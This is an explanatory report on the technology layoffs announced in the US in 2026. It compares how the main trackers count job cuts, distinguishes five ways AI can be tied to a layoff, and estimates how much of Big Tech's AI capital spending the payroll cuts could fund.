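# US technology job cuts and AI spending in 2026

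## The 2026 job cuts and the hiring that preceded them

In 2026 the largest American technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs while spending record sums on artificial intelligence. The *Financial Times* reported on 26 July that US technology companies had cut close to 140,000 jobs since January. It used corporate filings and data from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of the newspaper's findings, attributes nearly 50,000 of those cuts to Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, equal to about 6% of their corporate staff. Those four companies and Alphabet, Google's parent, were projected to spend well over $800 billion on AI that year.

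The total matches the 139,156 technology job cuts listed for January through June in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), up 83% from the first half of 2025. The *Financial Times* described this as more than a third of all layoffs announced in the country, but it is 31% of Challenger's total of 443,604 for all industries.

The pace of cuts then slowed. By the end of November, technology companies had announced 178,450 cuts, only 16% more than at the same point in 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). By subtraction, about 39,000 of these came between July and November, roughly half of the 77,000 announced in the same five months of 2025. The surge that made the news in July was therefore limited to the first half of the year. Technology still led every industry, with 26% of all announced cuts.

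These totals alone don't show how many people AI has replaced, because many of the same companies had been cutting jobs since 2022, after hiring on an enormous scale. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that technology executives typically credit AI with new efficiency "rather than admit that they overhired". Whether that is fair to them depends partly on how many people they hired and how much of that hiring they had already reversed before 2026.

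### The hiring boom and the layoffs that followed

The pandemic first led to layoffs in the industry. About 70,000 technology workers lost their jobs between March and December 2020, according to *Tech layoffs in 2023 are already one-third of last year's number* (Morris, 2023). Technology companies then went on a hiring spree from late 2020 through 2021, according to Roger Lee, a startup founder who has tracked the industry's layoffs since March 2020 on the website Layoffs.fyi. In *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026), Lee says companies hired to serve people who were working, shopping and socialising online, and that low interest rates made it cheap to raise the money. He says both the demand and the cheap money reversed early in 2022.

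Salesforce, which sells business software, is an example of how cheap borrowing helped companies expand their payrolls. During the pandemic, it borrowed $10 billion to help buy the office-messaging company Slack for $28 billion. In January 2023, it announced layoffs of 8,000 people, about a tenth of its staff, many of whom had come from Slack. The case appears in *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), a collection of articles from IEEE ComSoc, a professional society of communications engineers.

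Headcount at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows the whole cycle of hiring and job cuts. The company had 44,942 employees at the end of 2019, according to the company-data site TickerLeague, and almost twice as many, 86,482, three years later (Meta, 2023). By the end of 2023 the number had fallen 22% to 67,317 (Meta, 2024), still about 50% more than before the boom.

Alphabet and Microsoft reversed much less of their earlier hiring. Alphabet cut 12,115 jobs in 2023, yet its headcount fell by only about 8,000. Microsoft laid off 11,158 people and reported the same number of employees as the year before. IEEE ComSoc also reproduced a combined tally for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix. Amazon, with its warehouses, accounts for about 70% of their staff and so dominates the total. The other five shed around 29,700 jobs in their latest financial year but remained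 131,500 above their 2020 level, having reversed less than a fifth of their expansion.

This is consistent with Moretti's argument, since much of the headcount added during the boom remained in 2024. Meta fits the argument less well. It added about 11,500 people, net, in 2024 and 2025, after its big correction, and reached 78,865 employees. Any over-hiring behind its 2026 cuts would have to include some of that later hiring, which can't be attributed to the pandemic.

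The layoffs began at startups early in 2022 and reached large companies late that year. Meta announced in November 2022 that it would cut more than 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff. By late January 2023, Amazon (18,000), Alphabet (12,000) and Microsoft (10,000) had also announced cuts. Layoffs.fyi had counted 54,101 technology layoffs for 2023 by January 20, and its full-year count was the highest in the site's history. The figures below are Layoffs.fyi's worldwide counts. *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports the one for 2026, and the averages are calculated from these figures.

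| Year | Employees laid off | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 | 155 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 | 221 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 257 | 477 |
| 2026 (to early September) | 123,305 | 289 | 427 |

In 2023, more than a thousand companies laid people off, many of them small. The right-hand columns show that by 2025 the number of companies had dropped by more than three-quarters, while the average layoff had more than doubled. Some of this change may be an artefact, since the site lists only layoffs it can verify, and small ones are presumably the easiest to miss. Still, the 2025 and 2026 layoffs look more like decisions by a limited number of large firms than the result of an industry running out of money.

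Whether technology job cuts declined after 2023 also depends on the source. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts cuts planned by US-based employers, reports an increase from 133,988 in 2024 to 154,445 in 2025 in *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributed the 2025 cuts to the industry's fast turn to AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade".

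Employers seldom mentioned AI during the largest wave. In 2023, Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts, and it recorded only about 17,000 such cuts across all industries in 2023 and 2024 combined. It then recorded 54,836 in 2025 and 101,743 in the first six months of 2026. Technology companies can cut more than a quarter of a million jobs in a year with hardly any employers citing AI, so the size of the 2026 cuts is weak evidence that AI caused them.

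### What counts as a job cut

News reports use "job cuts", "layoffs" and "job losses" more or less interchangeably. Most of the 2026 figures are for *announced job cuts*, which are reductions that employers say they plan. These may take months or years, may fall abroad, and may be met partly by waiting for people to leave. In an extreme case outside technology, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld). CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that the Challenger figures do not separate layoffs by when they are due to happen.

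*Attrition* is the fall in headcount when a company does not replace people who leave. The chipmaker STMicro said in 2025 that it would lose 5,000 people over three years, about 2,000 of them through attrition. A *voluntary buyout* is a payment to employees who agree to leave. Some layoff counts omit buyouts. Challenger's count includes at least some, and lists 9,819 cuts across all industries as voluntary buyouts for the first half of 2026.

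These measures can differ widely for the same company. Suppose a company starts the year with 20,000 employees and announces 1,000 job cuts in February. Over the following months it dismisses 700 people, another 200 accept a buyout, and 100 resign from posts that it then closes. It also hires 1,300 people for other teams, so it ends the year with 20,300 employees. It would be accurate to report 1,000 cuts based on the announcement, 700 based on dismissals alone, or a gain of 300 employees based on the annual report.

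In early 2025, Meta announced a cut of about 5% of its workforce, around 3,600 people, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described as a way to move out low performers faster (Fortune, 2026). The company still finished the year with about 4,800 more employees than it had at the start.

A headcount reported shortly after a layoff announcement can also mislead, because it may not reflect the cut at all. Meta reported 86,482 employees at the end of 2022, 20% more than a year earlier, but that figure still included most of the 11,000 people it had laid off that November in its largest layoff up to then.

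### Five ways AI and a job cut can be connected

A company that says it is cutting jobs "because of AI" may mean different things. Layoffs.fyi's *AI Layoffs Tracker* counts a layoff as AI-related if the company or the press linked it to paying for AI investment, replacing people with AI, or responding to disruption that AI has caused in the market. A fuller list has five connections between AI and layoffs, and the evidence for each is different. The examples used here are invented.

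In the simplest case, *replacement*, AI now does work that the dismissed employees did. For example, a software company might close its 200-person help desk because a chatbot already answers customers' questions. Evidence of replacement would be a system that was in use before the cut and handles about the same volume of work afterwards, with no rehiring and no contractor abroad doing the rest. Such claims are easiest to check in customer service. IEEE ComSoc listed 5,000 layoffs at Salesforce in 2025, many of them in customer service, where AI agents had taken over a significant portion of client contact.

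In *funding*, the company cuts payroll to free money for AI spending, whether or not AI can do the work. For example, a cloud provider might dismiss 500 salespeople to help pay for a data centre and divide their accounts among those who remain. The signs are mostly financial: spending exceeds the cash coming in, and executives present the savings to investors as an offset. The jobs cut need not be ones that AI can do well, so a cut that falls evenly on every department, including those where AI is of little use, suggests funding more than replacement.

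A company may also cut jobs in one area and add them in another because it is turning to AI products or skills, which is *reorganisation*. For example, a games publisher might close its 300-person virtual-reality studio and advertise 250 posts for machine-learning engineers. Transfers, job advertisements and a fairly steady headcount would all be evidence of reorganisation. Challenger counted 14,761 planned hires at technology companies in the first half of 2026, up from 5,510 a year earlier. This is at least consistent with some reorganisation, but the number is about a tenth of the cuts and does not separate AI posts from others. The "market disruption" on the Layoffs.fyi list counts as reorganisation when a company responds by changing what it sells. If the company only shrinks because its customers have left for an AI product, AI has caused the cut without doing any of the dismissed people's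 work.

*Anticipation* means that managers cut jobs now because they expect AI to do the work later. For example, an accounting-software firm might dismiss a third of its programmers in March because its chief executive expects coding agents to be good enough by Christmas. The dates and what happens next matter most, since a wrong expectation should lead to missed deadlines or rehiring.

Even employees can easily mistake job cuts made in anticipation of AI for replacement by AI. One laid-off worker, who is in a legal dispute with her former employer, told The Irish Times (2026) that the company had pressed staff to use AI and was "using us to train something that [would] ultimately replace us". She was describing what she believed the company was preparing, and her account leaves open whether the system ever did her job.

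The last connection is *AI washing*, which means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes, such as earlier over-hiring or weak sales. For example, an online retailer that doubled its staff in 2021 and has missed its sales targets for a year might tell investors that AI has made 800 employees unnecessary. Suspicion is reasonable when the affected teams hardly use AI, when they are the teams that grew fastest in the boom, or when the company made similar cuts a few years earlier and gave a different explanation. Companies can also have a financial motive to mention AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* cited the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a switch to AI. However, a company that gains from mentioning AI may still be telling the truth.

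A single layoff can involve several of these at once. In 2026 Meta decided to lay off 8,000 people to offset its AI investment and said it might move another 7,000 into AI-related roles, which combines funding and reorganisation, according to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026). Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at the bank RBC, attributed the year's cuts at the big companies both to a correction of pandemic-era hiring and to a need to free capital for AI, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *US tech shed close to 140,000 jobs this year* (2026). On that view, a company that cites only AI is leaving out one of two reasons, which is less misleading than inventing one.

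Commenting on the June figures, Andy Challenger mentioned three of the connections together, saying of artificial intelligence that companies were "restructuring around it, automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". But his firm's table of reasons for job cuts has a single line for artificial intelligence, which can include both a programmer whose work an AI agent has taken over and a recruiter whose salary went towards a data centre.

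## How the job cuts are counted: 120,000, 140,000 and 196,000

Three widely circulated totals for technology layoffs in 2026 had different dates. Layoffs.fyi had counted more than 119,800 people at 196 companies by 23 June, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted 139,156 by the end of June. The job-search platform TrueUp had counted 196,349 by 23 October, according to Gonzales (2026) in *Tech Layoffs 2026*.

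Differences in dates explain only part of the gap between the totals. For the same period, calendar year 2025, Layoffs.fyi counted 122,549 layoffs and Challenger counted 154,445. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) gives TrueUp's count as about 246,000. Differences in method alone can therefore double the total.

### Challenger: plans announced by employers based in the US

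Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by industry, state and stated reason. According to CME Group, the series is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Those departments receive *WARN notices*, the advance notice of a mass layoff that US law requires from larger employers. Challenger also uses company statements and filings. *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) attributes most of that month's 18,720 technology cuts to a workforce reduction reported in Dell's latest annual filing. Annual filings cover a year that has already ended, so many of the cuts counted as announced in March had probably happened months earlier.

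Most entries, however, are planned cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) notes that Challenger records the announced figure when an employer gives a range or a multi-year plan. CME Group points out that an announced cut can consist of vacancies or planned openings, and that some cuts never happen because circumstances change. But the series also leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a long period.

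"US-based" describes the employer, and the workers who lose their jobs may be elsewhere. Challenger assigns each cut to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. Its state figures suggest that it often assigns large cuts to headquarters. In January 2026 the delivery company UPS announced 30,000 cuts and Amazon 16,000, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High* (2026). The state totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026) imply 31,415 cuts that January in Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, and 19,526 in Washington, Amazon's home state. UPS operates across the country, so Georgia's total makes sense only if Challenger assigned nearly all of the UPS cuts there. Amazon's 16,000 cuts were worldwide, and Challenger seems to have included them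 in the US count in the same way.

June may be a more extreme case. Cognizant, an IT-services company based in New Jersey, was cutting up to 15,000 jobs worldwide, and Dayanand (2026), in *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring*, expected India to take the largest share. New Jersey's total in the Challenger series jumped from 2,354 in May to 12,688 in June. No industry except technology announced more than 4,296 cuts nationwide that month, so a technology company probably accounts for most of the jump. Challenger doesn't name the company, but Cognizant is the obvious candidate. If it was Cognizant, a large part of the 15,503 technology cuts in June will fall on people in India.

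#### Which companies count as technology, and where Block belongs

Challenger sorts employers into 30 industries, and its "Technology" category excludes three that many readers would include: FinTech (7,122 cuts in the first half of 2026), Electronics (4,100) and Telecommunications (2,269). Adding them would raise the first-half total by about 10%, to 152,647. Challenger counts Amazon's January cuts under Technology, although the company is also a retailer and runs a large warehouse network.

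Challenger must have counted the job cuts at Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, under Technology rather than FinTech. On 26 February Block announced plans to cut more than 4,000 jobs, about 40% of its workforce, according to Fortune's *She joined Block to build AI weeks later AI cost her job* (2026). Challenger recorded only 110 FinTech cuts in February and 672 in the whole first quarter. Only Technology, Education and Industrial Goods had more than 4,000 cuts in February, and of these Block fits only Technology. CFO Dive (2026) also names Block, alongside Amazon, among the technology companies behind the early surge.

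So adding the FinTech line gives a broader total without counting Block twice. The addition made a bigger difference as the year went on. FinTech companies announced 5,731 cuts in May alone, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) attributes most of them to companies that cited AI. By the end of November the FinTech total was 15,034, more than three times its level a year earlier.

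Technology's share of all American job cuts also depends on which industries count as technology. It was 31% in the first half, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas called "nearly a third". The *Financial Times* wrote "more than a third", which would be correct for the second quarter alone (39%), or for the first half if technology included FinTech and Electronics (34%).

### Layoffs.fyi, TrueUp and TradingPlatforms: worldwide lists

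Roger Lee's database at Layoffs.fyi lists more than 4,400 layoff events at over 2,900 technology companies worldwide since March 2020. Lee includes a layoff only if the media reported it, the company announced it, or he verified it in some other way. He leaves out rumours, and every entry links to a source. Layoffs.fyi describes its figures as a likely undercount because many layoffs go unreported.

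Lee counts a layoff as "verified" when there is good evidence for it. A company's announcement is enough, so the people may not have left yet. Lee's "verified layoffs" are therefore closer to Challenger's "plans" than they sound. Challenger and Lee probably differ more in how they handle companies that confirm nothing, or that confirm a layoff without giving a number. The site's published method also doesn't define a technology company, so Lee decides which companies count.

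TrueUp counts people affected by reported layoffs at technology companies. Gonzales warns that the figure includes announced reductions, not only completed layoffs, and that it covers all occupations. The total includes a recruiter at a software company but not a programmer at a bank, unless the bank counts as a technology company. Challenger also sorts cuts by employer, so the hundreds of IT jobs that General Motors cut in May belonged under Challenger's Automotive category.

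TrueUp also accepts large estimates early. It entered 30,000 job losses at Oracle for March, when the company had published no total.

TradingPlatforms, a trading-information website, compiles a fourth count from layoff announcements, WARN notices and independent reports. It had 153,965 job cuts worldwide by 2 July and 163,427 by early August. IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) gives the five largest groups in the August figure:

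| Type of company | Job cuts |
|---|---|
| Cloud and subscription software | 37,492 |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 22,633 |
| IT services | 16,756 |
| Social media | 13,592 |
| Enterprise software | 13,308 |

This is a wide definition of technology, and online shops and outsourcing firms make up almost a quarter of the total. TradingPlatforms uses a figure of 246,000 for 2025, the same as TrueUp's, and may have taken it from there. If so, its July statement that 2026 was on course to surpass 2025 compares counts from two different trackers and is weak evidence of an increase.

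### The counts on a common date

Challenger publishes monthly, while the other totals date from the day a journalist looked them up. The table below compares each of those totals with the closest Challenger figure. The Challenger figures for 23 June and 23 October are estimates that assume cuts were spread evenly over the month. TrueUp's figures for March and April are its mid-May total of 135,700 minus its rounded monthly numbers.

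| Date in 2026 | Challenger | Other count | Difference from Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 52,050 | TrueUp, about 101,000 | +49,000 |
| End of April | 85,411 | TrueUp, about 120,000 | +34,000 |
| 23 June | about 135,500 | Layoffs.fyi, 119,800 | −16,000 |
| Start of July | 139,156 | TradingPlatforms, 153,965 | +15,000 |
| Early August | 149,023 | TradingPlatforms, 163,427 | +14,000 |
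| Early September | 155,126 | Layoffs.fyi, 123,305 | −32,000 |
| 23 October | about 170,100 | TrueUp, 196,349 | +26,000 |

TrueUp's total of 196,349 is about 57,000 higher than Challenger's 139,156. About 31,000 of that gap comes from the difference in dates, since Challenger's own total kept rising between June and October. The other 26,000 comes from differences in method. In June, the gap between Challenger and Layoffs.fyi was about 19,000. The one-week difference in their dates explains perhaps 4,000 of that, and method explains the rest.

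Layoffs.fyi's worldwide list has fewer layoffs than Challenger's count of US-based employers partly because Challenger's count also includes some cuts abroad, as the Amazon entry suggests, and plans that may take years. Lee's stricter rule on evidence also keeps the Layoffs.fyi total down. In 2024, however, Layoffs.fyi had the higher total, with 152,922 against Challenger's 133,988, so no constant factor converts one series into the other.

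The gap between TrueUp and Challenger almost halved between March and October. One reason is timing. In March TrueUp counted almost 50,000 layoffs and Challenger 18,720, a difference roughly equal to TrueUp's entry for Oracle. In April Challenger counted more, with 33,361 against about 18,600 at TrueUp. Meta may be part of the explanation. TrueUp included Meta's layoffs in April, but Challenger's total for California that month works out at only 8,645 across all industries, barely more than the 8,000 people Meta was dismissing. In May the state's total jumped to 35,101, so Challenger probably entered Meta then. This makes month-by-month comparisons between trackers risky, even when their totals over a longer period are fairly close.

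Earlier figures in the live databases also change. Between 23 June and early September, Layoffs.fyi added 93 companies but only about 3,500 people, or 38 per company, compared with an average of about 600 earlier in the year. By 2 July, TradingPlatforms had listed reported cuts of about 5,500 at Microsoft alone. The most likely explanation is that Lee lowered some earlier entries, which would mean that the June total printed in newspapers is no longer the site's total for June.

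The trackers also differ on whether 2026 was worse than 2025. Challenger's technology count passed its full-year 2025 figure in August, and Layoffs.fyi's count had passed its own 2025 total by early September. TrueUp's count averaged about 660 people a day up to 23 October, slightly below its 2025 average of about 670.

### Oracle counted three ways

Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, shows how much a single company can affect these totals. TrueUp counted 30,000 job losses there. TradingPlatforms counted 25,754 in early July and 25,254 in August, apparently because it revised the figure. Oracle published no layoff total, but its annual report shows that its workforce fell by about 21,000, from about 162,000 at the end of May 2025 to 141,000 a year later.

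These figures need not contradict one another, because the fall in headcount is a net figure. It equals layoffs plus other departures, minus hires:

21,000 = people laid off + people who left on their own − people hired

Oracle's headcount alone doesn't show how many people it laid off. If Oracle hired as many people as left on their own, it laid off 21,000. If it hired 4,000 more than left on their own, it laid off 25,000, and if it hired 9,000 more, it laid off 30,000. It could also have laid off fewer than 21,000, if it didn't replace many of the people who resigned.

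The periods also differ. Oracle's financial year runs from June to May, so its net fall includes layoffs in late 2025 that the trackers count in their 2025 totals. TradingPlatforms' July figure includes a recent round of about 600 cuts in Romania, some or all of which may have come after the financial year ended. As with Meta in 2022, the reported headcount may also include people who had already received notice.

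Challenger has not published its figure for Oracle. In its March report, it said only that the company had reportedly begun layoffs without releasing a total. In Texas, where Oracle has its headquarters, Challenger recorded 19,712 announced cuts across all industries in April, compared with 2,015 in May. If it counted Oracle's cuts in Texas that April, as its treatment of Amazon and UPS suggests, its figure for Oracle was below 20,000. That would be at least 10,000 lower than TrueUp's figure and would explain almost a third of the gap between the two counts at the end of April.

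Of the three figures, 21,000 is the best measure of how much Oracle shrank, because it comes from the company's own accounts. The other two are estimates of how many people Oracle dismissed. They are uncertain enough to affect the industry total, since Oracle made up 22% of all the layoffs TrueUp had counted by mid-May.

### The monthly figures from January to November

Challenger's series is the best of the four for following the year, because it has a fixed monthly schedule and a matching figure for the year before. The next table gives its technology figures. Some of them, including those for September and October 2026, are differences between successive running totals. Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026) gives the September total.

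| Month | 2026 | 2025 | Running total, 2026 | Change in running total from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 7,488 | 22,291 | +198% |
| February | 11,039 | 14,554 | 33,330 | +51% |
| March | 18,720 | 15,055 | 52,050 | +40% |
| April | 33,361 | 27,021 | 85,411 | +33% |
| May | 38,242 | 10,598 | 123,653 | +65% |
| June | 15,503 | 1,498 | 139,156 | +83% |
| July | 9,867 | 13,037 | 149,023 | +67% |
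| August | 6,103 | 12,988 | 155,126 | +52% |
| September | 10,799 | 5,639 | 165,925 | +54% |
| October | 5,576 | 33,281 | 171,501 | +21% |
| November | 6,949 | 12,377 | 178,450 | +16% |

The monthly figures from January to June add up to 139,156, and April and May account for more than half of that total. Monthly cuts more than tripled between February and May, and May's figure was the sector's highest since August 2024. In early June, it would have been fair to say that job cuts were accelerating.

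The widely quoted increase of 83% over 2025 came a month later. Cuts fell 59% from May to June, but the increase still rose from 65% to 83% because June 2025 had only 1,498 cuts.

Technology companies announced 39,294 cuts from July to November, about half the 77,322 announced in the same months of 2025, but that comparison also depends heavily on October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) records 33,281 cuts in the sector that month, when Amazon began a round of 14,000. If October is excluded from both years, the decline is 23% instead of 49%.

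The evidence for a slowdown within 2026 is much stronger. The monthly average fell by two-thirds, from about 23,200 in the first half to 7,900 between July and November. Andy Challenger called the decline in June typical of summer, and the series is not seasonally adjusted. But a summer lull should have ended by autumn, and October had the fewest cuts of any month of the year.

Other trackers also show the slowdown. TrueUp counted about 1,000 people a day up to mid-May and fewer than 400 a day from then until late October. TradingPlatforms' rate fell from roughly 840 a day in the first half to about 260 in the five weeks after 2 July. The trackers use different rules and sources, so their agreement makes it very unlikely that the slowdown is an artefact of Challenger's method.

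Technology companies announced 102,391 job cuts in the first quarter of 2023, nearly twice as many as in the first quarter of 2026.

### What the counts leave out

None of the four counts measures how many jobs the technology industry lost. Attrition is the hardest part to see, because if an employer stops replacing people who leave and announces nothing, trackers have nothing to record. Cancelled openings can also go uncounted. In the spring, Meta dismissed about 8,000 people and cancelled plans to hire 6,000 more, according to Dayanand, whose total of 10,400 roles cut at Meta in the first half excludes those openings.

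Challenger's data show some voluntary buyouts, with 9,819 listed for the first half of 2026, 9,295 of them in April. The April figure is close to the number of American employees to whom Microsoft offered buyouts, although Challenger names no company. If the entry is Microsoft's, it probably counts everyone eligible for the offer, and fewer people may have left.

The counts mostly leave out contractors. They work for an agency or for themselves, so a technology company can end their contracts without announcing a job cut. When a large supplier did the work, the lost jobs may be counted under another industry. UPS announced its 30,000 cuts after it ended its business with Amazon, and those cuts count as Transportation.

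The counts of cuts also exclude new jobs. Challenger tracks hiring plans separately. Technology companies announced 250 hires in the first quarter and 11,250 in May, the month their announced cuts peaked. By the end of August the total was 19,751, compared with 5,570 a year earlier. Subtracting these hires from the cuts would not show how many jobs were lost overall, because companies publicise big recruitment drives but rarely announce routine hiring.

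Ordinary layoffs often go unannounced too. Challenger counted 60,620 cuts announced by US employers in all industries in March. The government's survey of employers found 527,000 layoffs that month in professional and business services alone, a sector that includes many technology jobs, according to CFO Brew.

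## What the companies spend on AI and what payroll cuts can pay for

Funding is the easiest of the five connections to test with arithmetic, because the largest companies publish their spending plans and a rough cost per employee is enough to estimate what their job cuts save.

Most of the money goes on *capital expenditure*, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. In May 2026, the figure usually cited for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together was $725 billion for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Invezz, *Is Big Tech's $725B AI splurge being funded by mass layoffs?*, 2026). *Tens of Thousands of Tech Workers Are Being Laid Off in 2026* (Lair, 2026) points out that this is an upper bound, the sum of the highest figures in the companies' forecasts.

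The forecasts have changed since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists them for January, July and October, and the May column below combines figures from Invezz and Lair. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
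| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640+ | up to 725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total has barely moved since May, but only because Microsoft's figure fell while Amazon and Alphabet raised theirs. Microsoft most recently lowered its figure by $5 billion because other firms delivered computing capacity late, so the spending is mostly delayed rather than saved. The October total is 76% to 80% above the $410 billion spent in 2025. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Amazon and Alphabet have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

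Totals above $800 billion include a fifth company, which varies by source. The *Financial Times* figure of "well over $800 billion" includes Oracle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives $828 billion, of which up to $88 billion is for SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes Elon Musk's AI business, xAI.

### What the money buys

Computing equipment takes the largest share of the spending. Alphabet's finance chief said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. At Microsoft, about three-quarters of the quarter's $45.2 billion went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Part of that spending reflects higher memory and storage prices, so not all of the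 increase buys extra computing power.

The companies' forecasts don't separate AI from other spending. Alphabet comes closest, saying that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure is for technical infrastructure to support AI. Amazon's total is the least reliable guide to AI spending because it includes warehouses. The company's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter, or 65%. If that share held all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion would go to other parts of the company. The four companies' AI spending in 2026 is therefore probably closer to $650 billion than to $725 billion. It may be lower still, because AWS also sells ordinary computing and storage, which many customers use for work unrelated to AI.

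The companies also define capital expenditure differently. Amazon's forecast covers only cash spending, while Meta's includes some lease payments (Meta, 2026). Microsoft reported $45.2 billion, of which it paid $39.4 billion in cash (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). Leases probably account for most of the gap of almost $6 billion. These differences are too small to affect the comparison with payroll.

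### How salaries and data centres affect cash and profit

A salary reduces a company's cash and profit in the same year. If the company dismisses someone who costs $300,000 a year, both improve by about that amount in each following year, once it has paid any severance. But pay in company shares reduces profit without using cash, so dismissing employees who receive shares saves less cash than their full cost. Alphabet's share-based pay came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter.

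A data centre reduces a company's cash when the company pays for it, but its cost is deducted from profit gradually, over the years the company expects to use it. The amount deducted each year is called *depreciation*. A company that buys $100 billion of servers and expects them to last five years deducts $20 billion a year. Over six years, the period Alphabet generally uses, the deduction falls to about $16.7 billion a year.

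The next table follows the six-year case, in billions of dollars. The last column assumes that the company spends another $100 billion every year.

| Year | Cash spent on the first purchase | Depreciation on the first purchase | Depreciation if the company buys as much every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
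| 6 | 0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |

In the last column, depreciation keeps rising for six years even though spending stays flat. The big companies' spending is growing quickly, so most of the effect on their profits is still to come. The cost of buildings takes even longer to show up in full. Alphabet, for example, depreciates its data centres over seven to 40 years.

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its *free cash flow*, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026). Its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash, and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. Depreciation rose 49% in a year to $8.4 billion, but was still less than a sixth of what Alphabet spent on new assets. Besides investing in AI infrastructure, Alphabet used cash to pay a European fine and build up stocks of AI chip systems to sell.

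When free cash flow is negative, a company must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter.

### What 50,000 job cuts save

Several people who follow the industry describe the layoffs as a transfer of money from staff to computers. Andy Challenger said in a statement quoted by CBS News that even where AI isn't replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026) includes an estimate by Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, that Meta's 8,000 job cuts could save $3 billion a year. Mahaney expected the company to put the savings "back into investment spend". Lair goes further and calls the layoffs "the financing".

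Mahaney's estimate works out at $375,000 per job, including benefits and shares if he counted the full cost of an employee. Meta pays unusually well, and some of the nearly 50,000 people cut at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft worked in countries with lower salaries, so a range of $250,000 to $400,000 seems reasonable:

50,000 × $250,000 = $12.5 billion a year

50,000 × $400,000 = $20 billion a year

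A full year of savings would equal 1.7% to 2.8% of $725 billion. It would cover five to nine days of spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at their third-quarter rate.

Even this range overstates how much of the AI spending the job cuts could fund, because it ignores severance and assumes that every cut takes place and nobody is rehired. It also counts Oracle's cuts in the 50,000 jobs but leaves Oracle's spending out of the $725 billion. An analyst at the bank Jefferies projected $769 billion for the five companies together, which lowers the range slightly, to between 1.6% and 2.6%.

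Much deeper cuts would not close the gap either. If 50,000 people are about 6% of the four employers' corporate staff, the total is roughly 830,000. Dismissing all of them would save between $210 billion and $330 billion a year, less than half of $725 billion. Lair makes a similar calculation for Meta: its total payroll of about $27 billion is less than a fifth of the top of its spending range. These figures are hard to reconcile with the description of layoffs as "the financing".

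Most of the money for AI has to come from sources other than payroll cuts, mainly the cash the businesses generate and, increasingly, investors. Alphabet raised $41 billion from notes and new shares in three months, at least twice what the 50,000 job cuts would save in a year.

### Why the savings can still matter

Comparing one year of savings with one year of capital expenditure understates what layoffs contribute, because the savings recur. If the companies leave the 50,000 jobs unfilled for six years, about the life of a server, they save between $75 billion and $120 billion, or 10% to 17% of the 2026 spending. But they intend to spend at least as much again in 2027, so comparing six years of savings with one year of spending overstates the contribution.

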